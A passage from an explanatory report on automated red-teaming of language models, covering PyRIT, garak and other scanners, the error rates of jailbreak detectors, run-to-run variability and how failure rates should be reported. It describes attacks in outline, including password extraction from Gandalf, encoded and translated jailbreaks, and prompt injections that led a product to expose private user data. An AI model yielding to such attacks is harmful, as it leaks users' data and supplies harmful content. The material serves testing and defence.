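In one conversation on level 1, the attacker model sent general questions about keeping passwords safe. The first two replies contained only general advice, and the scorer correctly returned false. It returned true for the third, which ended with a secret word, COLOLOCO, but the paper gives the password as COCOLOCO. Unless one of these is a misprint, the scorer accepted the wrong word. On level 2, it accepted a reply that listed the letters P, O, T, E, N, I, A and L, although the password, POTENTIAL, has a second T. A person could reasonably call this a partial leak, but entering those eight letters would not pass the level.

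A tester who had planted the word could search the replies for it. This would have rejected both of these answers but missed another conversation in which Gandalf gave the correct password with spaces between its letters. Most kinds of harmful content also have no single word to search for.

A loop that stops at the first "true" also makes a scorer's errors add up. Suppose the scorer wrongly accepts a harmless reply with probability *f*, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success in *n* harmless replies is

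1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a scorer errs on 2% of turns, the chance of at least one error in eight turns is about 15%. PyRIT's scorer may have a different error rate, but a longer conversation gives it more chances to be wrong.

### Testing Phi-3 before release

Microsoft's red team used PyRIT on a larger scale before the company released Phi-3, a series of small open-weight models. Over six weeks the team tested candidate versions in 15 categories of harm, including phishing, hate speech and election information. It imitated less skilled attackers, who asked directly for harmful content in one message or over several turns, and more skilled ones, who used encodings, translations into less common languages and published jailbreaks. PyRIT ran the simpler conversations, and people ran the more elaborate ones.

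After the team reported problems, the developers trained the model further and the team tested it again, a routine that Microsoft calls a break-fix cycle. Harmful replies became much less frequent in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warned that their percentages overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the team had written the prompts to provoke harmful replies.

The cycle resembles patching, but it only lowers the failure rate, whereas Apache's programmers could block a particular kind of file path. Doing this before release was important because Microsoft cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

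### What the red team learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues, many of whom had also built PyRIT, drew eight lessons from them. They credited PyRIT with moving the team away from entirely manual testing, letting it try many more strategies, and making it practical to repeat a prompt often enough to estimate how likely a failure was. Microsoft had reported in 2024 that, in one test of a Copilot assistant, the team generated several thousand prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks.

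Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless wanted to keep people in charge of the work. They found that language models could judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contained hate speech, but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so the team turned to experts for those.

In other cases people first had to decide what counted as a failure. The team tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative, and was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. In another operation, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the images by hand. One picture of a male boss with a female secretary proves little, so the team looked for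 a pattern across many images. Metasploit has no equivalent, because a single successful break-in proves a vulnerability.

Testers can usually reproduce an ordinary software vulnerability, explain it and judge its severity. When a prompt makes a language model give a harmful reply, they may not know how likely the prompt is to do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. People may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

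This difference is smaller when the target is a whole application. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions. It used another injection to get the product to write a script that called those functions. The team then ran the script and extracted private user data. This result was as easy to check as a Metasploit shell. People had written the injections by hand.

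Some flaws in AI products have nothing to do with the model. A video-processing product that the team tested used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media program, which let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a crafted file. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The older tools and patching still work for this kind of flaw.

In the study, a team describes its own experience and partly assesses its own tool. It doesn't compare how many failures people and PyRIT each found, so readers can't judge from it how much of the work still needs people. Models have also become much better attackers and judges since January 2025, and some tasks that needed an expert then may not now. Microsoft has since brought in more people. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, introduced a programme in which universities,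 independent researchers and regional experts help the company test its AI systems.

### How the tools entered the security industry

Security companies and AI developers have begun to buy the makers of such tools. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, the maker of a widely used open-source program for testing language-model applications (see also Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents*, 2026). OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. Neither company disclosed the price, but according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, investors had reportedly valued Promptfoo at $86 million in 2025. By November 2026, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) described Promptfoo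 as part of OpenAI.

That month the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced an agreement to buy Dreadnode, which tests models and agents for weaknesses before their release. Will Pearce, a Dreadnode founder, had worked on Counterfit at Microsoft. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that put the price at $95 million. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of January 2027.

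Dreadnode's platform ranks the problems it finds by severity and links them to standards that security teams already use. Agent Security Index lists more than 70 attack strategies, 600 transforms (which alter prompts) and 130 scorers for the platform, which is divided into much the same parts as PyRIT. The index also lists the security company Zscaler as the owner of SPLX, another maker of testing tools.

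garak and PyRIT took a different route. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed both among the tools that members had contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, runs the alliance as one of its own. The alliance had formed a week earlier, and it also proposed rules for reporting AI incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) wrote of members handing over code. But both tools were already open source, and the contribution does not seem to have changed who runs them. In November, Agent Security Index still listed them under the names of Microsoft and NVIDIA.

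Microsoft also contributed RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that developers can rerun whenever their software changes. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research company IDC, questioned how anyone would validate tools that many people contribute to and manage openly. As of that August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance.

### What ownership may do to testing

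OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which people use to test its models against those of its competitors. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a note by the investment research company Sacra, suggests that businesses using models from several suppliers may come to see Promptfoo as biased and prefer an independent tool. So far this is a concern about incentives, not evidence that OpenAI has weakened a test. The same concern applies to Microsoft and NVIDIA, which also develop both models and testing tools. All three companies publish their tools' code, so outsiders can look for missing attacks or lenient scorers and add their own. Outsiders have less influence over which attacks run by default, and many users will never change the defaults.

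Commercial demand may matter more than bias. OpenAI lists the risks for Frontier as prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and agents that break company policy. Businesses have more reason to pay for protection against these than for a study of how a chatbot answers a grieving user or whom an image generator draws as the boss. Microsoft's red team found the last two kinds of failure hard to measure, which also makes tests for them hard to sell as part of a security report. If security companies become the main developers of these tools, testing will probably improve fastest for the failures that most resemble ordinary security breaches.

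A commercial owner can also keep its attacks private, which is useful because model developers cannot train against prompts they have never seen. But customers then have to trust the owner's count of failures, whereas anyone who doubts a result from garak or PyRIT can read the code that produced it.

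## Four scanners compared: how often detectors misjudge an answer

To find out how often a scanner's count of failures is wrong, people have to judge the same outputs themselves. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) did this for garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. Giskard, from a company of the same name, takes a description of an application and uses language models to write attacks for it. CyberSecEval, from Meta, focuses on models that write code. One of its tests gives a model the ten lines that precede a known piece of insecure code and checks whether the model reproduces the mistake.

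### The comparison of October 2024

The Fujitsu team ran the four scanners against Meta's Llama 3 8B, Cohere's Command R, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using nearly 5,500 prompts. Each scanner used its own detectors to determine which attacks had succeeded. The researchers then read 1,045 of the attacks and replies, labelled each attack a success or a failure, and compared their labels with the detectors'. They left out ambiguous replies, which made their labels more reliable, but detectors probably do worse in ordinary scans, where such replies also occur.

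| Tool | How its detectors mostly work | Prompts | Reported jailbreak success against GPT-4o | Highest detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | String matching | 3,947 | 55% | 26.4% |
| CyberSecEval | Pattern matching | 1,008 | 48.6% | 19.8% |
| PyRIT | A language model | 330 | 9% | 22.7% |
| Giskard | String matching and language models | 190 | 7.8% | 15.6% |

The last column gives each tool's worst result for one type of attack on one model. garak's worst result came from attacks on Command R that exploit a model's biases about matters such as ethnicity and religion. Brokman and colleagues equate this result with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

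The researchers concluded that the detectors of PyRIT and Giskard, which use language models, were more reliable than the fixed rules of garak and CyberSecEval, and they rated PyRIT best. But some of the smallest error rates cannot be right as printed. The rate for PyRIT's longer conversations with Command R is 0.1%, yet the researchers labelled only 45 such conversations, so a single error would give a rate above 2%. If these entries are proportions with a stray percent sign, so that 0.1 means 10%, Giskard does slightly better than PyRIT on average, and both still do better than the other two.

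These versions of the tools are now two years old, but a newer study involving some of the same researchers found a similar problem in garak. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) judged garak's results with several detectors, which disagreed strongly in 22 of 25 attack categories. The choice of detector could raise or lower a reported attack success rate by up to 33%.

### Three ways to judge an output

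A detector can err by counting a harmless output as a failure (a false positive) or by missing a real failure (a false negative).

Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that early jailbreak studies used string matching and counted an attack as successful unless the reply began with a stock refusal. This method produces a false positive whenever a model neither refuses nor says anything useful. Brokman and colleagues give an example of a false negative from Giskard. A model playing a jailbreak character said it was willing to make "unethical content", and the detector did not flag the reply because it treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal.

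Trained classifiers depend less on exact wording, but many detect something other than what the tester is checking for. A toxicity classifier may flag a reply that insults the user without giving the forbidden information, and may pass polite instructions for making a poison. Classifiers can also fail on outputs unlike their training data. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had to filter out replies that contained only an end-of-text marker, because their classifier counted them as harmful.

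A language model used as a judge can take context into account, but it may misapply its instructions or follow bad ones. In one of Giskard's tests, the target properly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers. The judge counted the refusal as a failure because it lacked a way for users to report problems, which was one of the requirements a second model had drawn up for good answers. PyRIT's judge made the opposite error when an attacker asked for two answers to the same question, one normal and one without restrictions. The target refused in the first and explained how to hide one's tracks online in the second. The judge identified the explanation in the second answer but rated the whole reply safe because it treated any refusal as sufficient.

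### When real failures are rare

The effect of a detector's errors depends on how often the target really fails. Suppose a scan produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1%, or 100, are real failures. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it reports 80 true hits and 495 false ones. About 14% of its hits are real, and the measured failure rate is 5.75%, almost six times the true rate.

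Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If *a* is the true failure rate, *r* the share of real failures that the detector catches (its recall) and *f* the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags (its false positive rate), then on average

measured rate = *r* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In the example, real failures contribute 0.8 percentage points and false positives 4.95. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation, where the false positive rate accounts for most of the error when violations are rare. If 20% of the outputs were real failures, the same detector would report the right rate, because 400 false hits would offset 400 missed failures. Above 20%, it would report too low a rate. So a larger share of a scanner's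 hits will be false when the model is safer.

A tester who knows the detector's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

*a* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In this example, the formula gives (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%. But the tester has to estimate *r* and *f* from outputs that people have labelled, and a small error can badly distort the result. If the false positive rate is really 4%, the scan will measure a failure rate of 4.76%, and a tester who assumes 5% will calculate a true failure rate below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *r* and *f* are then close together and the formula divides by the difference between them.

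### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, either by training one for the task or by giving a general model written instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with human labels on 596 replies. The trained judge, a classifier from the HarmBench test collection, caught 97% of the replies labelled harmful, and 84% of the replies it flagged had that label. Three general models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. Gao then took the harmful replies each judge had caught and added only a sentence of refusal at the start. The general models reversed their verdicts on 39% to 88% of these replies, while the classifier reversed its verdict on 0.4%. However, anyone can download the classifier and search for text that fools it, and Gao succeeded for 21 of 30 replies. The general models had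 at most 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models or better instructions may well give better results.

Mu's results support this. Mu tested six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same newer 27-billion-parameter model for the five methods that needed a general model. The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second, and wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless replies. A method that asked the same model for one overall verdict did worse, and about 35% of the replies it flagged in the second set were harmless. The instructions given to a judge therefore matter a good deal, although JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, which its developers created.

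Even a false positive rate of 3.9% would produce 386 false hits in the worked example, compared with at most 100 real ones. The rate might be lower in an actual scan, because the second set contained no refusals, which are usually easier to judge.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found automated judges much less reliable. They collected 6,642 replies that one such judge had flagged as harmful, from four open-weight models that they had either attacked or simply asked for harmful content. People rated only 1,437 of the replies, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) Four other judges then assessed a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average did little better than a coin toss. The HarmBench classifier, which had agreed with people on 90% of the replies in Gao's test, was right about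 45% of one model's replies to harmful requests made without an attack, and 58% of another's.

The choice of sample probably explains much of this difference. Gao used the examples that HarmBench's developers had assembled to validate the classifier, whereas Schwinn and colleagues kept only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. Their result is therefore a better guide to a scanner's hit log, which also contains only replies that a detector has flagged, and does not mean that judges guess at random across a whole scan.

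### Comparing attack success rates

Detector errors would matter less for comparisons if they were the same for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft show how differing errors can distort a comparison. In their example, two models both fail on half of all attempts, and the detector classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly. For the first model, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, so it reports a failure rate of 60%. For the second, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so it reports 46%.

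Published results contain larger discrepancies. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When fixed rules were used to judge the answers, the jailbreak succeeded on 24% of requests to Haiku and 40% of requests to Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model looked safer.

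Studies also count success differently. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one, but they gave their own attack 392 tries at each request and the older one a single try. Some supposedly harmful requests are also harmless. A collection that Chouldechova and colleagues examined includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and a helpful answer to it counts as a successful attack.

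The four scanners sent GPT-4o different prompts and used different detectors, so the gap between garak's 55% and Giskard's 7.8% does not show which tool attacks better or how safe the model is. For comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success in advance and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

### Re-judging the hits

Having several models judge each hit again can also reduce false positives. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, did this in June 2026 after running automated attacks on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. One model scored the replies during the attacks. Three others (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) then judged every apparent success again, and Franco counted only those that at least two found harmful. This left 702 successes against Fable 5 and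 1,620 against Opus 4.8.

According to Franco's later version, one of the three judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it examined, so a hit needed only one more vote. Franco replaced the panel with five judges from different companies and required four to agree, which lowered the totals to 620 and 1,315. For the three most successful types of attack, the new panel confirmed between 16% and 60% of the flagged replies. The new judges also differed in strictness. Of all the replies they examined, including some from a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%.

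Schwinn and colleagues found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong because they share weaknesses, so requiring more judges to agree does not remove every false positive. A panel also cannot recover failures that the first model missed, because it reviews only the answers that model flagged.

### Hits as leads for a person to check

A defender of scanners can answer that scanners are meant to produce leads, which a person should check before anybody acts on them. In the worked example, that person would read 575 outputs instead of 10,000, and about one in seven would be a real failure instead of one in a hundred. A single confirmed failure shows that the model can fail in that way, whatever the detector's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" but criticize the comparison of rates.

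The defence holds if somebody reads the hits in full and knows what counts as a failure in the application. In a small manual sample of confirmed hits, Franco found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. Someone who only skims such a reply could mistake it for a safe one. One of the two people who checked Gao's altered replies made this mistake twice in 80 cases.

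Checking the outputs a detector flags does not reveal the failures it missed. In the worked example, 20 real failures are among the 9,425 outputs that the detector passed. A person who read 200 of those at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of the 20. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that even a reported failure rate close to zero is uninformative when the detector is poor, based on tests of a judge that missed most of the problems in agents handling customer transactions.

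The defence also fails when people use the attack success rate without reading the hits, for example to rank models or to decide whether one is ready for release. The false hits then remain in the result. To reduce their effect, Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several hits for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Garak's detector quality measurements include precision (the share of hits that are real) and recall, with confidence intervals where there are enough labelled examples. These figures can help a user estimate how many hits are false, but they may not hold for a model whose replies differ from the labelled examples, or for a scan in which real failures are much rarer.

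## Repeated scans of one model: results that change between runs

Even with a perfect detector, a scan can give different results when a tester repeats it on the same model. Suppose a tester has 100 prompts, each of which makes the model fail 2% of the time, and collects five replies to each, as garak does by default. If a prompt has failure probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

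1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 2% and *n* = 5, this is 9.6%, so the scan flags about ten of the 100 prompts. A second scan the next day also flags about ten, but on average only one prompt appears on both lists. The tester might conclude that somebody fixed nine weaknesses and introduced nine new ones. With 100 replies per prompt, each scan would flag about 87 prompts, and about 75 would appear on both lists.

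Results change between runs for three reasons. The choice of tokens is random, rounding errors vary with the other requests a server is handling, and the supplier of a hosted model may change it without telling anyone. Testers can average out the random choices by collecting more replies, and can remove the rounding differences by running the model themselves. If the supplier has changed the model, the earlier results are out of date.

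### Random sampling

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often refusals depend on chance. The experiment sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, without any jailbreak, to four open-weight models. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random draw. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose replies did not all get the same label.

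| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Some of these flips are only between a refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The flips were also concentrated in requests where it is debatable whether an answer does harm. A closer look at Llama classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. All four models are small, and larger or newer ones may be more consistent.

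Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt. At temperature 1, a single reply from Llama matched the majority label of five replies for 90.3% of requests, and the majority of three replies matched it for 94.8%. But the majority label only shows what a model usually does, so a tester looking for rare failures needs many more replies. If a model gives bomb-making instructions once in 20 replies, its majority label is "refusal", and three replies will probably all be refusals.

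Collecting more replies to each request can reveal more jailbreaks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model known for refusing. In the baseline test, a model judge counted no successes. When the team collected 100 replies to each request at temperature 0.8, a common default, the judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be false positives, which accumulate over 100 replies, and some of the replies were incoherent. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that observed jailbreaks rose sharply as the number of replies went from small to moderate, and more slowly after that.

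An average failure rate can hide these differences between prompts. The attack success rate is 2% if two prompts out of 100 always fail and the rest never do, but it is also 2% if all 100 prompts fail 2% of the time. In the first case, every scan gives the same result, so collecting 100 replies per prompt finds no more failing prompts than collecting one. In the second, about 87 of the prompts will, on average, fail at least once in 100 replies each.

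Raising the temperature can spread successes across more prompts without raising the overall success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 49 combinations of sampling settings. The share of replies that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one.

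Repeating a plain request can work almost as often as using a jailbreak. The same team took 160 requests from another study, sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests were harmless. Anyone who reports how often a jailbreak succeeds at least once in 50 tries should also report the same figure for the plain request.

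### Requests that share a server

At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score, so one might expect identical replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why they often differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

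0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to register next to 10²⁰. A language model adds up many numbers for each token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up the additions and so their order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost the same score scores higher. The rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

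A user gets varying replies to the same prompt because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations a model normally uses to produce text give the same result every time for the same batch. Those operations are not affected by parallel parts of the processor finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed for the variation.

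In the company's test, the model Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company also wrote versions of the basic operations that always add in the same order, regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new versions took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a widely used program for running models, could also produce identical replies across runs.

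Changing the batch size can turn a refusal into compliance. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models at temperature 0 with different batch sizes. Automatic scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 suspicious cases, 22 labels changed with the standard software and none changed with software that fixed the order of addition. A larger test of 15 models found rates between 0% and 2.39%, and labels changed from compliance to refusal about twice as often as from refusal to compliance.

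Larsen's rates at temperature 0 are far higher, at 5% to 12%, but they don't measure only the effect of batching. Larsen counted a request if any of five replies got a different label, and the judge was inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge still assigned mixed labels for nine of them. Batching therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the variation between ordinary scans. It matters most to someone who needs to reproduce a particular reply.

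Temperature 0 can also hide failures, which is a more serious drawback. The model in the earlier worked example complies in 4.7% of runs at temperature 1 but will refuse every time at temperature 0. If the application runs at temperature 1, the scan's steady result applies to a setting its users never get. Fixing the random seed causes a similar problem, since it repeats one draw and leaves the others untested.

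### Changes to a hosted model

Someone who scans a hosted model in March and again in June may not be testing the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, each one model on one supplier's service. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token and the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate because of batching, so the team compared averages from one 24-hour period to the next and counted only large jumps.

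They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a one-in-five chance of changing within three months. Rates varied by supplier, from no detected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks. The method works only on endpoints that return token probabilities, as 23% of those on one large marketplace did.

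Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Users could run these models themselves, but many rely on a copy on a host's server, where they can't see which version is running. The host might, for example, store the parameters with fewer digits to save money. Chauvin and colleagues could not tell whether the model or the equipment had changed, or in what way. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

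Suppliers also apply undocumented settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists temperature adjustments, limits on unlikely tokens, penalties for repetition and default instructions. It also describes a dishonest practice in which a supplier sends some requests to a cheaper model but charges for the advertised one. A scan of such a service would measure a mixture of two models.

A tester can guard against this by sending a fixed set of harmless control prompts before and after each scan. If those answers also shift, the model or its settings have probably changed. If the supplier still offers the old version, it is better to test both versions during the same hours, alternating between them. With a downloaded model, the tester can simply keep the file.

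### What a clean or improved result can show

Suppose a scan finds no failures at all. The highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one that would produce *n* harmless replies in a row 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If all *n* replies in a test are harmless, the 95% upper limit on the model's rate of harmful replies is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 300 harmless replies, the true rate could still be about 1%. Medical statisticians published this rule in 1983 for trials in which no patient had suffered a side effect, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of language models. If a model fails 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 replies to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, the tester needs about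 300,000 replies.

Kaur also calculated how much a clean result should change someone's mind about a model's failure rate. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a test of 520 prompts with no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common kinds of harm but much too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

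These calculations assume that the replies are independent and represent the use that matters. A tester who sends one prompt 300 times learns about that prompt, while one who sends 300 prompts once each learns about the average for prompts of that kind. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes a study that did both, with 384 attacks run 50 times each. The number 384 comes from the standard formula for estimating a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence:

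*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

An attacker, however, does not pick prompts at random, and one wording that works is enough.

A drop in the number of failures after a fix can also be due to chance. Suppose a prompt produced 10 failures in 100 replies before the fix and 4 in 100 afterwards. The failure rate appears to have fallen by more than half. The usual test assumes that nothing has changed and that both samples have the combined rate of 7%:

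*z* = (0.10 − 0.04) / √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.66

A difference at least this large, in either direction, would then arise by chance about one time in ten. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about one in six. This is weak evidence that the fix worked, though it may well have. If the true rates are 10% and 4%, the tester needs about 280 replies from each version for an 80% chance of finding a difference that meets the usual threshold of one in twenty.

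### What a report should state

So nobody else can check the result "the model failed 4% of the time." A usable version might read: "4 of 100 replies to this prompt failed (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%), at temperature 1, without a system prompt, on the version and host named below, on 3 December." The interval is the range of failure rates that fit the count reasonably well. For 10 failures in 100, it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, which overlaps with the first range.

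A scan report should state the number of replies per prompt, because that number can reverse a comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna, one that rewrites the request and one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Rewriting had a success rate 32 percentage points higher across the requests when it was allowed up to 25 replies and the story was allowed one, but 50 points lower when both were allowed up to five. The report should also state whether the failure rate is the share of replies that failed or the share of prompts with at least one failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave this unclear, and that readers usually can't recalculate the figures because the researchers didn't keep detailed enough records.

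The settings include the temperature, any limits on which tokens the software may draw, the system prompt (the builder's standing instructions) and the maximum length of a reply. Kadadekar would add the batch size and the serving software, and recommends testing with exactly the ones users will get. The tester may not be able to find these out for a hosted model, which makes the date especially important, because a reader can use it to check whether anyone has detected a change since.

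garak covers part of this. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists options for the number of replies, the random seed and the score that counts as a hit, and the tool's log keeps every reply. According to the review site AppSec Santa, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates. Such an interval covers the luck of the draw, but it can't allow for a model that changed halfway through the scan or for prompts that differ from real attacks.

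### Flaky tests and race conditions

Programmers call an automated test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next although the code hasn't changed, perhaps because a network was slow or another test left data behind. They commonly rerun the test and accept a pass, which is often reasonable because they have reason to think the test is at fault. In a safety scan, however, the occasional failure is what the tester is looking for, so rerunning the scan until it passes discards the finding.

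Security specialists have also long dealt with vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit only some of the time. An attack on a race condition succeeds only if two operations happen in a particular order. Dirty COW, a bug in the core of Linux that became public in 2016, let ordinary users change files they were only allowed to read. The attack program repeated the two operations until the timing was right. Security specialists treated the bug as a real vulnerability even though most single attempts failed. In the CVSS guidelines, needing repeated attempts to win a race is one example of a condition that lowers a severity score.

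Attackers can retry a prompt in the same way. In Larsen's experiment, at least one of the 20 replies complied for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. For those 454, the median number of tries an attacker could expect to need was two. They include requests that the models usually granted, and they leave out any that the models granted too rarely for a compliant reply to appear among the 20.

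Once programmers have seen a failure caused by a race condition, they can find the two operations in the code and force them into a safe order. The attack then never succeeds, and a colleague can confirm this by reading the change. In a language model, however, the random draw is intentional and no line of code contains the mistake, so testers have to count the model's failures before and after a fix to find out whether it worked.

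The batching effect is closer to an ordinary intermittent bug, because engineers know its cause and can remove it. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the randomness of language models is no reason to tolerate the effect. Removing it makes a test easier to reproduce but does not make the model safer. A prompt that gets a harmful reply at temperature 0 will then get the same reply every time.

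## Scanners that inspect model files

Some model scanners inspect a downloaded model file and never send the model a prompt. They look for code that an attacker has hidden in the file and that would run on the computer of anyone who loads it. The file is the same each time it is read, though the model's replies may change between runs. Security specialists have dealt with malicious files for decades, and their conventions work well for hidden code but less well for a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only under certain conditions, such as when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

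### How loading a model can run code

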